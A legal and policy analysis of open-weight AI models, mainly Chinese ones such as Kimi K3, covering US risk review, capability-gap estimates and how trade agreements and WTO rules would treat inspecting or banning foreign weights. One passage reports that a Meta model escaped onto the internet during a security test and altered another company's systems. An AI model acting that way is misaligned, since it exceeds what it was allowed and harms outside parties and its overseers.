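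Some critics of the Chinese labs see a trade problem because they think state-backed companies are giving models away to drive American rivals out of business. Stout doubts this because a lab that gives away its weights has no obvious way to raise prices later and recover its losses. But Stout underrates Moonshot's requirement that large resellers of K3 sign a separate agreement, which the House Homeland Security Committee describes as the start of a "monetization phase". Still, Moonshot can't charge more for copies that people already hold, and it would have to compete with every other open model.

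### The federal risk review

Officials have disclosed little about the voluntary pre-release review set up by the executive order of 2 June, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy attributes this partly to the campaign against a ban by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy also opposes a general ban, but thinks open models should still undergo safety checks.

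The apparent policy of excluding open-weight models from the review has an odd result in Meta's case. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would take that model out of the review.

A review can measure what a model is able to do without its safeguards, as well as test the safeguards themselves. This matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it after release. It is also the better answer to the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, but this is incomplete, because removing them from a downloaded file is much easier and nobody can see it happen.

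MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail, and argues that it could enforce a ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. That would keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary users, though determined criminals could still find copies abroad. A voluntary system offers no way to block a model. The American and British governments tested K3 while Moonshot was still offering it only as a hosted service, and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, but they had no power over the release.

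### How far behind the Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, has made the most careful estimates of the gap. CAISI (2026) compared 35 models on 16 sets of tests, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The probability that a model solves a task is then

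$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times the odds, and should solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. The estimate of an eight-month gap comes from V4 Pro performing about as well as GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier.

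DeepSeek's own results suggest a gap of only about two months. This differs from CAISI's estimate because the two used different tests. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro got 90 percent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. CAISI's estimate seems more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't prepare for private ones.

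Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a smaller gap in hacking ability. It put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

Nobody has published a comparable overall estimate of how many months behind K3 is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder says in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that these results lend support to the distillation charge. They might, because Fable's safeguards block hacking, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about it. But a lab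 with fewer chips could also lag without having distilled anything. On a broader index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 was only about three points behind the strongest closed model.

All these figures cover models released by July 2026. They also aren't enough to determine what a company would lose by switching, because price matters too. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, but the results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. American open models are also improving. The start-up Reflection AI released its first, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in October.

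### How many people use them

Chinese models handled roughly 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. OpenRouter is one marketplace, and it attracts developers who want to compare models and prices. Its figures exclude the many companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and people who run models on their own machines. They also measure text rather than spending, and include customers outside the United States.

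Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* puts Chinese models at 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, but cautions that downloads don't translate directly into products or revenue. A company's automated systems can download the same file many times, and a single copy can serve a million customers.

Research papers give a better idea of who chooses these models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Among the 2026 papers that relied on only one family of models, 44 percent used an open-weight family, and Chinese families made up about 60 percent of that use. But the use was concentrated in China. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that 37 percent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions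 used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9 percent of papers with no visible link to China.

Scientists aren't typical customers, but the contrast suggests that worldwide totals overstate American dependence, so a ban would probably affect a smaller share of American users than the OpenRouter figure implies. Some affected companies would still have a lot to replace. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's.

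## Source-code clauses in digital trade agreements

Governments sometimes require a foreign company to hand over its technology to a regulator, a local partner or the public before it can sell in their market. Since 2018, a number of trade agreements have restricted such demands with a source-code clause. Such a clause could make it harder for a government to inspect a closed model or force a developer to publish one. It doesn't affect developers who publish their weights by choice.

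*Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) explains that the clauses respond to what trade officials call forced technology transfer. The United States and European countries complained that China and others made foreign companies disclose valuable know-how in return for market access, sometimes through registration or certification procedures that required more information than necessary.

### Four clauses compared

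The oldest of the four is article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a 2018 agreement among eleven Pacific countries that Britain has since joined. It comes unchanged from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States negotiated and then abandoned. According to the text reproduced by KEI, a group that campaigns on intellectual property, no member may require a person or company from another member to hand over or give access to its software's source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Governments can still make a company change its code to comply with the law, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy, but the clause has no general exception for regulators who want to read the code.

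The US–Mexico–Canada agreement (USMCA) drops the mass-market limit and extends the protection to any algorithm expressed in the source code. Article 19.16 lets a regulator or court demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023). The chapter does not apply to government procurement.

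Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement, in the part headed *Digital Trade*, leaves out the words "as a condition for". On its face, it forbids any compulsory demand for source code, even one unrelated to market access. But it makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities, regulators acting under online safety laws, and the enforcement of intellectual property rights.

India and the EU released the text of their agreement in February 2026, subject to legal revision until signature. Article 9.9, in *Digital Trade* (2026), from India's Department of Commerce, is broader than the other three clauses in that it also covers conditions on exports, but its exceptions for regulators are also much wider. Authorities may require access to source code, even as a condition for import or sale, to check compliance with laws that pursue a legitimate public aim. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial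 intelligence" among those aims.

| Agreement | Demands it forbids | What regulators may still do | Voluntary transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition for market access | Require changes to the code | Allows terms on source code in commercially negotiated contracts |
| USMCA, 19.16 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for market access | Obtain code for a specific investigation or proceeding | Not mentioned |
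| EU–UK, 207 | Source code, whatever the reason for the demand | Obtain code under online-safety or competition law | Expressly outside the ban |
| India–EU, 9.9 | Source code, as a condition for market access or export | Obtain code to enforce laws with a public aim, including before sale | Expressly outside the ban |

All four agreements also have general and security exceptions, which a government can invoke if the specific ones don't help.

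Each clause protects only people and companies from the other member countries. In Canada, for example, an American developer would be protected but a Canadian one would not. China belongs to none of the four agreements, and RCEP, the large Asian trade pact it did join, has no source-code clause, as Irion notes. Moonshot therefore couldn't rely on these clauses, except perhaps if a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore owned the software. None of the four agreements links the United States with the EU, so the clauses wouldn't help Anthropic against an EU inspector either.

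### Are weights source code, or an algorithm?

None of the four agreements defines "source code", so a tribunal would start from the term's ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

The ordinary meaning of "source code" counts against including model weights. Irion cites a dictionary that defines source code as "a program in a source language", which a computer must convert into object code before running it. Weights are not written in a programming language. An article on computer services in the EU–UK agreement defines computer programmes as sets of instructions, and weights do not naturally fit that description because they are lists of numbers.

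People who work on inspecting AI systems also tend to treat source code and model weights separately. In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) put weights among the inner workings that an auditor may need to see, and code among the surrounding materials, with data and documentation. In *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, Bertuzzi (2026) lists source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure as three separate things the European Commission could inspect under its draft rules for enforcing the AI Act.

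The best argument for including weights is the purpose of the clauses. If they exist to stop governments from extracting a foreign company's most valuable technology, it would be strange to protect fairly standard code but not weights that were very expensive to train. It also seems arbitrary for protection to depend on which file holds the weights. If a bank's credit-scoring program had twelve weights typed directly into the code, the clause would protect them, and it is hard to see why moving them to a separate file should change that. Irion adds that the ordinary meaning of source code doesn't exclude machine-generated programs.

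USMCA offers a further argument for protecting weights. It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and a trained model carries out a definite sequence of multiplications and additions, with the weights as multipliers. However, the agreement protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code". A language model's code expresses the general steps, which can be the same for two models with very different abilities, while the weights are stored separately. The India–UK agreement is clearer on this point. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) reports that a footnote in the India–UK agreement protects algorithms embedded in source code but not their expression in other forms, such as documentation. A file of weights seems to be one of these other forms.

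The narrower reading seems better. If the negotiators had wanted to protect all valuable technology, they could have written "technology" or "trade secrets", but they wrote "source code". They also didn't mention object code, the part of ordinary software that weights most resemble. This reading is still a prediction, because nobody has brought a case on the question. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from an association of trade-compliance professionals, found no completed dispute under USMCA's digital chapter. It suggests that the three countries could clarify the status of weights in a side letter, though it found no formal proposal to do so.

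The clauses matter to AI developers even under the narrower reading, because a government that wants a model's weights will often want its training code too, and training code is source code under any reading.

### A regulator asks for a closed model's weights

Suppose an American company sells access to a closed model in Canada, and a Canadian regulator wants to examine the weights for hidden behaviour. If weights aren't source code or a protected algorithm, the source-code clause doesn't apply and the regulator can examine them under Canadian law.

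If a tribunal treated the weights as protected, the regulator could still demand them for a specific inspection, provided it kept them secret. It probably couldn't make every developer deposit its weights before launch, because that would be a general condition for sale. The table shows how the answer would differ under the other agreements, also assuming that weights are protected.

| Agreement | Weights for one investigation | Weights from every developer before launch |
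|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Arguably allowed, if the company can keep selling in the meantime | Forbidden for mass-market software, unless a general or security exception applies |
| USMCA | Allowed, with safeguards | Probably forbidden, unless a general or security exception applies |
| EU–UK | Allowed for online safety or competition; otherwise needs a general or security exception | Arguable under an online-safety law |
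| India–EU | Allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with safeguards, to enforce a law on safe AI |

Kushe reads the India–EU clause much more strictly, as allowing access only after a case is under way. The text doesn't support this well. It lets authorities require access "as a condition for import", which would make little sense if they always had to wait until the product was on the market. It also covers bodies that assess whether products conform to the law, and much of that work happens before sale. Kushe more convincingly points out that the agreement doesn't require companies to keep the logs and other records an auditor would need.

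A more serious limitation is that the exceptions mostly give access to courts and public authorities. The India–EU text covers private assessors only when they exercise powers delegated by a government. Jones and colleagues expect much AI auditing to depend on private firms, researchers and others outside government. They argue that auditors do weaker work when they can only send a model questions and read its answers, and that developers have been reluctant to offer more access voluntarily.

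Irion goes further and argues that the clauses also block laws that require access to a model's programming interface, because the interface is written in source code. This reading seems too broad, since a researcher who sends a model ten thousand test questions uses the interface without seeing the code behind it. Jones and colleagues still recommend that future agreements expressly exclude interfaces, which would easily settle the question.

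With an open-weight model, the regulator needs legal powers only for what the developer kept back, such as the training code.

### Openness by choice and openness by order

The clauses prohibit governments from requiring disclosure, so they do not apply to voluntary releases. That includes Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3 weights, which no government forced, and would include a British or Canadian developer's decision to publish everything, including its training code.

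The EU–UK and India–EU clauses confirm that the ban doesn't apply to voluntary transfers "on a commercial basis", such as under a freely negotiated contract. A free upload may not be commercial, but it doesn't need this exception because the ban doesn't cover it.

Open-source developers once worried that the Trans-Pacific clause might conflict with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to supply its source code. A court that enforced such a licence might seem to be ordering the kind of disclosure that the clause forbids. In a submission reported in Techdirt's *Open Source Industry Australia Says Zombie TPP Could Destroy Free Software Licensing*, an Australian industry group warned that the agreement could destroy the country's open-source sector. American specialists disagreed. The Software Freedom Law Center's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015)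 found no adverse effect on free-software licensing, distribution or government acquisition. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which opposed the whole agreement, also expected no dramatic effect on copyleft. They seem to have been right, since the copyright holder sets the condition and the user accepts it in return for permission to copy.

Irion complained in 2022 that digital trade law took no account of open-source licences. At least one newer agreement, the 2026 agreement between Australia and the EU, does address them. Article 11.13 provides that nothing in it prevents a person from licensing software "on a free and open source basis" (World Trade Institute, *Australia*, 2026).

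Compulsory openness is harder to reconcile with the clauses, and whether they allow it depends on what the government offers in return. Suppose Canada subsidizes the training of large models and requires recipients to publish the weights. An American-owned company can refuse the subsidy and still sell its model in Canada, so publication isn't a condition for import, distribution, sale or use. USMCA's source-code clause would therefore allow the requirement even if weights counted as source code. The CPTPP and India–EU clauses have similar wording and should allow it too.

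The effect of the EU–UK clause is less certain because it forbids requirements of any kind. In 1990, a panel under the WTO's predecessor treaty held that terms a company accepts to get a government benefit can count as "requirements". A French company with a British research grant might use that reasoning to resist publishing its code. Britain would reply that a grant agreement is a freely negotiated contract, though a research grant isn't clearly a commercial contract.

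Suppose Canada banned the sale of any model whose weights aren't public. If the source-code clause protects weights, the ban would clearly breach it. USMCA's exception for investigations wouldn't help Canada, because it requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure and the ban is meant to force disclosure. Canada would have to show that it needed publication for security or another protected purpose, even though a confidential inspection would usually be enough.

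If weights aren't protected, the source-code clause wouldn't cover that law, but it might cover a more ambitious one. The G7 ministers' definition of "Open Source AI" includes the training code, so a government that required foreign developers to meet that standard before selling would be demanding actual source code. The clauses may therefore allow a country to mandate open weights but not open source.

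The AI Act avoids this problem because it rewards publication with lighter duties but doesn't require it.

### What happened to source code in the AI Act

In January 2021, before the Commission proposed the AI Act that April, Irion presented a study to members of the European Parliament and the Commission. The study concluded that the EU's negotiating position on source code, especially at the WTO, would limit the EU's ability to regulate AI for consumers' benefit (University of Amsterdam, *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation*, 2021).

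In 2022 Irion asked the Commission's trade department for its internal assessments of the clause. The request, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (2022), was partly successful. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the documents Irion obtained show that the trade department made several requests to the digital policy department about the draft Act. The article reports that the Commission restricted public authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code on the basis of a digital trade agreement.

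The final Act makes access to source code a last resort. National authorities can see the code of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to judge compliance, and have found tests and documents insufficient. The Commission's 2021 proposal would also have let outside assessment bodies see the source code where necessary. The final text instead gives them access, also as a last resort, to the trained model "including its relevant parameters", meaning its weights.

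That change would make sense if the drafters believed that trade commitments protected code but not weights. It doesn't prove they did, because Parliament and the member states rewrote much of the proposal, and companies had their own reasons to keep their code secret. The documents show that trade officials influenced the draft, but not how much access European regulators would otherwise have had. For general-purpose models, the Act still lets the Commission request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

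In 2023 the European Commission refused to give a non-governmental organisation some of its trade department's papers on the AI Act, arguing that releasing them could weaken its negotiating position in digital trade talks at the WTO and with individual countries. It released more of them in September 2024, after the Act had passed and some of the talks had ended, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*.

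### Protection from forced transfer, and its price

American officials and technology companies defend the clauses as protection for property. *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), lists protection against forced disclosure of source code and algorithms among the agreement's benefits. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes this protection as one of the digital trade chapter's most important commitments.

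CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, rejects the complaint that the rules leave too little room for regulation. It argues that USMCA's digital commitments have proved durable and flexible enough for governments to change their domestic laws, and that countries have copied them in agreements without the United States.

The copying shows that trade negotiators like the clauses, but it is weaker evidence that the clauses leave regulators enough freedom. Nobody knows how flexible article 19.16 would be in a dispute, because no USMCA case about it has been completed. The AI Act episode also suggests that a clause can have effects even without a dispute, if officials narrow a law in advance to avoid a possible breach.

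Irion also objects that the clause's strongest supporters, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, aren't known for forcing transfers of source code. Yet they put the clause in agreements with one another, which Irion explains as an effort to set a standard for later talks with other countries. That is a reasonable negotiating strategy, but it means the parties accept limits on their own regulators in the hope of eventually limiting regulators elsewhere.

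Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove the clauses and strengthen the rules on trade secrets, so that a government could demand information but would have to keep it confidential. Failing that, they want a narrow definition of source code and a broad exception for regulation, like the one the EU insists on for personal data. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital-rights groups, is similarly concerned that the EU's digital agreements with Singapore and South Korea could restrict the enforcement of existing EU digital laws and the writing of new ones.

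The European Parliament took up part of this criticism in May 2026 in a resolution that doesn't bind the Commission, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*. Parliament asked for trade agreements that preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act. It also asked for civil society and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms, which goes well beyond the exceptions in the EU's own agreements.

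### The American reversal of 2023

For years the United States was among the main supporters of a source-code clause at the WTO, where dozens of members were negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce. Canada, the EU and Japan also backed one, while China and some developing countries opposed it. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew US support for the clause and for rules guaranteeing free flows of data and banning requirements to store data locally.

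The office of Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, said that many countries, including the United States, were still deciding how to regulate data and source code, and that trade rules shouldn't prejudge the outcome. Congress was considering laws on privacy, AI and the power of large technology companies. Progressive Democrats such as Senator Elizabeth Warren had argued that a rule keeping source code secret could stop officials from checking algorithms for discrimination or unfair competition.

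Business groups and members of both parties objected. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for trade, called the decision a win for China because American companies would have less protection from foreign governments that demanded their technology.

Tai's reason was weak for ordinary investigations, which the USMCA clause already allowed, but stronger for AI. If Congress had required developers to submit their most powerful models for testing before release, a clause like the USMCA's might have prevented it from requiring source code from foreign developers. But the withdrawal didn't change existing agreements, so the United States was still bound by the source-code rules it had agreed with Mexico, Canada and Japan.

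The agreement text that WTO negotiators settled in July 2024 has no source-code clause. In 2026, according to ICPA, 67 members adopted an interim pathway towards that agreement.

The United States has since pursued digital rules mainly through bilateral deals. In July 2026 it declined to renew USMCA in its current form, which triggered annual reviews but left article 19.16, the source-code clause, in force. The clause became controversial that month, when commentators and interest groups argued over whether it conflicts with rules that would require AI developers to report incidents and document their safety work. ICPA found no government proposal to change the clause.

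### Do any trade agreements commit governments on open models?

Burri and Polanco, cited by Irion, found digital trade rules in 188 of the 353 trade agreements concluded between 2000 and 2020. Commitments specifically on AI are newer and much weaker. For example, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020, has an article on AI under which the parties need only endeavour to promote ethical and governance frameworks. The agreement has no source-code clause.

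The EU's agreements in the comparison are vaguer still. The agreement with Britain provides for exchanging information on "emerging technologies", and the list of subjects for cooperation with India doesn't name AI. The European Parliament's resolution asks the Commission to include dedicated provisions on AI cooperation in all future digital trade agreements.

The more important changes to source-code clauses have been to their exceptions, which *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements* (2025) examines in light of generative AI. The CPTPP clause of 2018 doesn't mention regulators' investigations. The EU's agreement with Australia lets authorities see code "at any time" for an inspection under their laws, including laws against bias, and its agreement with India lists AI safety as a reason for access. Negotiators seem to have taken some of the criticism into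 account, although the older clauses remain in force.

None of these agreements obliges a government to permit the publication of weights, accept foreign open-weight models or regulate open models more lightly than closed ones. The Australian sentence on open-source licensing comes closest, but it only clarifies that the source-code article does not ban such licences. It would not stop Australia or the EU from restricting the publication of powerful models under another law.

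## Customs duties, services commitments and non-discrimination: could a ban on foreign weights stand?

The general rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are older than digital trade agreements but may protect foreign open-weight models better. They contain no reference to AI, and no WTO panel has ruled on a measure against an AI model, so whether a government could lawfully ban foreign weights depends on which rules a tribunal would apply to a downloaded file.

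### Good, service, digital product or none of these

A download of Kimi K3 resembles both a box of drives, which is a good, and paid access to Moonshot's servers, which looks like a service. The user gets a file to keep and copy, as with the drives, but no object crosses the border. WTO members have discussed such transmissions since 1998 without agreeing on how to classify them. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* says an answer is more urgent now that more goods contain AI.

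Trade lawyers who have written about AI tend to favour classifying it as a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that classifying generative AI generally as a good is untenable. Meltzer (2023) expects many models to reach customers as services, through programming interfaces and the cloud. That reasoning suits hosted models well but is weaker for a weights file that the user keeps and runs without the developer's help.

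| If a tribunal treats downloaded weights as | Customs duties | A ban on one country's models | An export licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good | Allowed, up to any limit the country has promised | Forbidden, unless an exception applies | Forbidden if officials can refuse or long delay it, unless an exception applies |
| A service | Don't apply, though internal taxes can | Forbidden as discrimination between countries, unless an exception applies | Hardly limited |
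| A digital product, in agreements that use the term | Usually banned | Forbidden for products of other member countries, unless an exception applies | Not covered |
| None of these | No clear rule | No clear rule | No clear rule |

Whether weights count as goods also affects which trade rules apply to technical requirements. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base product rules on international standards or justify departing from them, but as Meltzer notes, it covers only goods.

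Some newer agreements use the category "digital product" to avoid the old dispute over whether digital trade is in goods or services. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, defines a digital product as a computer programme, text, video or other digitally encoded product that can be sent electronically and is "produced for commercial sale or distribution". A note to the definition leaves the goods-or-services question open. Weights fit this definition much better than they fit the term "source code".

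It is less clear whether free weights qualify, and no tribunal has ruled on the point. If "commercial" modifies only "sale", any model produced for distribution is a digital product. If it also modifies "distribution", a free model needs some business purpose. K3 would probably pass either test, since Moonshot charges large resellers and sells hosted access to the same model. A model that a university gives away might fail the stricter test.

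Under article 14.4 of the CPTPP, a member must treat digital products from other members at least as well as similar products from anywhere, including its own territory. A member couldn't ban a Japanese open-weight model while allowing a similar British or American one, unless an exception applied. China isn't a member, but the article also covers products "first made available on commercial terms" in a member country. A Chinese lab that first launched a paid model in Singapore might therefore benefit if Singapore brought the case.

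The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Model Digital Economy Agreement*, a template written for a group that includes Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Pakistan, has a similar rule. But under the agreement, the rule requires nothing beyond what a country has already promised in services and investment agreements, so it might add nothing for a country that has promised little on computer services.

### Customs duties on a download

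In 1998 WTO members made a temporary agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed it about every two years. Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026), a Reuters explainer, lists software downloads among the transmissions covered. The United States, the European Union, Canada and Japan wanted to make the agreement permanent. India and some other developing countries objected to losing the revenue, which a UN study put at $10 billion for developing countries in 2017. An OECD study found that they could largely make up the loss by charging value added tax on imported digital services.

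Ministers failed to extend the moratorium at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Whether to extend it was just about the only substantive decision they faced, according to *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (Trade β Blog, 2026). The WTO's General Council, which runs the organisation between conferences, also took no decision when it met in October. *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) described the moratorium as lapsed.

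A government can therefore now charge a duty on downloads unless it has promised elsewhere not to. It would still need a tariff category and a way to collect the money. Indonesia created such categories in 2018, with a rate of zero.

A free model is hard to charge duty on. Most duties are a percentage of a good's value, and the WTO's valuation rules start from the price paid, which here is zero. Where there is no sale, customs officers turn to substitutes, such as the price of similar goods or the cost of production. Nearly all of K3's cost lies in training, and nobody knows how many copies to divide it by. Even the box of drives might attract little duty, because a WTO decision lets customs authorities count only the value of the medium carrying the software or data.

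A government could charge duty by file size instead. At one cent per gigabyte, the duty on a copy of K3 would be $15.60. But customs officers would have to find the people who downloaded it, and someone who got a second copy from a neighbour would not have imported anything.

The lapse of the WTO moratorium does not affect trade between countries that have banned these duties in their own agreements. The agreement between Britain and Australia, for example, bans them on electronic transmissions "including content transmitted electronically". That wording matters because some governments, including India's and Indonesia's, argued that the moratorium covered only the transmission and not what it carried. *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the newsletter Most Favoured Nation, quotes the clause and observes that neither country charged such duties or planned to, so the clause only guards against a later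 change of policy. RCEP, the Asian pact that includes China, is weaker because it links its members' duty-free practice to decisions by WTO ministers and lets members adjust it if those decisions change.

### The e-commerce agreement and its uncertain status

Sixty-seven WTO members want to restore the ban on duties among themselves through a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) contains the full text, most of which concerns electronic signatures, contracts and invoices, paperless customs, consumer protection, spam and personal data. Article 11 bans customs duties on transmissions between people or companies in different member countries, and expressly covers the content transmitted. Governments may still charge internal taxes.

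Of these subjects, only duties matter much for open weights. The agreement has no rule against discriminating between digital products. In article 13 the parties recognise the benefit of letting people use lawful internet services and applications of their choice, but the article requires no particular measure, and a government that banned a model would say the model wasn't lawful. Once in force, the agreement would stop Canada from charging a duty on downloads of K3 from China, but not from banning them.

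The participants include China, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Together, all participants account for about 70 percent of world trade, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). The United States, India and Brazil are not participants. The United States is pursuing its own e-commerce initiative with more than 20 members, according to Kanth (2026) in *WTO*.

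The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each of its member states, so 18 others would be enough. The group's coordinators called mid-2027 an ambitious but feasible target.

The participants wanted to make the agreement part of WTO law, but that requires consensus among all members, which they didn't get. They then added interim arrangements with their own committee and dispute procedure, and asked the WTO's director-general to keep the official copy and receive the acceptances. India asked on what basis WTO institutions were serving an agreement that the membership hadn't approved. In July 2026 the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States said the deal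 was not a WTO agreement. Pakistan said it did not object to the contents.

The New Zealand law academic Jane Kelsey, whom Kanth quotes, warns that groups of members could use the same method to bypass consensus on any subject. Her objection to the WTO's role is serious, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be void. Governments can make treaties with one another, and this one creates no rights or duties for members that haven't accepted it. It should be as binding between China and the EU as any other treaty.

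### A ban on one country's models

Suppose Canada forbids anyone in the country to host or use open-weight models developed in China. (The limits that Washington has actually imposed are much narrower and mostly concern what federal agencies buy. GATS, the services treaty, exempts such purchases from the rules discussed here.)

GATS covers measures "affecting trade in services", whatever technology delivers the service. Canada might argue that GATS doesn't apply because nobody was thinking of language models when members signed it in 1994, but Chander rejects this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*. In a dispute over films and music, the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included electronic distribution, because the meaning of a general term can change over time. Soprana's thesis on AI governance and trade law also concludes that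 AI policies affecting trade in services fall under GATS.

A ban on foreign weights would affect several kinds of activity, and the legal case differs for each. Under GATS, the origin of the service matters, not where the model it uses was trained.

| What the ban stops | Whose service it is | Who could complain |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot selling Canadians access to K3 from China | Chinese | China, with a strong case |
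| An American cloud company selling Canadians access to K3 from Oregon | American | The United States |
| A Canadian cloud company selling Canadians access to K3 | Canadian | China, perhaps, over Moonshot's reseller agreement |
| A Canadian university downloading K3 from Hugging Face and running it | American, if hosting a free file is a service | The United States, perhaps; China only if giving away weights counts as supplying a service |

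The university's case is the hardest. GATS doesn't require a service to have a price, so Hugging Face could be supplying one when it hosts a free file. Moonshot's release is harder to call a service, because Moonshot uploads a file once and does nothing for the people who download it. No tribunal has ruled on either question.

China's best claim over Moonshot's hosted service would be that Canada breached most-favoured-nation treatment, the rule against favouring one foreign country's suppliers over another's. The rule applies to nearly every service, even in sectors where Canada has made no commitments. Canada would be letting American and French companies sell access to their models while excluding a Chinese company because of where it comes from. China would have to show that the services are "like", which the Appellate Body has said depends mainly on whether they compete. The test results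 and prices that alarmed Washington in July 2026 would be good evidence that K3 competes with American models.

National treatment, the duty not to favour domestic suppliers, and market access, which bars numerical limits on suppliers and their output, apply only in sectors that a country has listed in its schedule of commitments. By Chander's count, at least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, although some are narrow. For illustration, we assume that Canada has promised open access to data processing from abroad.

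That may not be enough for every model. The UN classification that most schedules follow dates from 1991 and puts each service in one category, usually the most specific. A general chatbot could plausibly count as data processing, but Chander thinks an AI that diagnoses skin cancer would be a medical service. A Chinese medical model would then be covered only if Canada had made a commitment on health. Chander also argues that a country that opens medical diagnosis to foreigners can't make them use domestic AI, because that condition would make the commitment meaningless. An American diagnostics company that had built its product on K3 could use the same argument against the Canadian ban.

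If the commitment covers K3, the ban could be challenged under market access and, provided that similar Canadian models stay on sale, under national treatment too. The main precedent on market access is Antigua's case against American laws on online gambling. The United States had opened "other recreational services" to foreign suppliers, apparently without meaning to include betting. The Appellate Body held in 2005 that the commitment covered betting, and that banning supply from abroad amounted to a quota of zero.

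Canada could answer that it has excluded some models and left the market for data processing open, so its ban resembles a safety standard more than a quota. That argument would be reasonable if Canada had banned all models that fail a certain test, but it is weak for a ban based on nationality, because a Chinese developer can't avoid the ban by improving its model.

### Whether the ban is necessary

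GATS lets countries break these rules when necessary to protect public morals, public order or health, or to enforce lawful rules on matters such as privacy and safety. The public order exception applies only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Judges weigh the importance of the aim against the damage to trade, and consider whether the country could reasonably have done something less restrictive.

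Privacy would justify very little of Canada's ban. It is a plausible reason to stop Canadians from sending prompts to servers in China, but IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* points out that a model running on an organisation's own machines sends nothing to those servers. Canada would need another reason to ban downloads, such as hidden behaviour in the weights or the model's hacking capabilities.

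China would then propose alternatives to the ban. Chander gives the example of a country that bans automated decisions on insurance claims. Germany allows them but requires insurers to offer human review of refusals, so a complainant could argue that an outright ban isn't necessary. For hidden behaviour, the equivalent would be to test models and keep them out of power stations and hospitals until they pass. Testing is a poorer alternative if the worry is hacking, because the danger comes from people who want the model to attack others.

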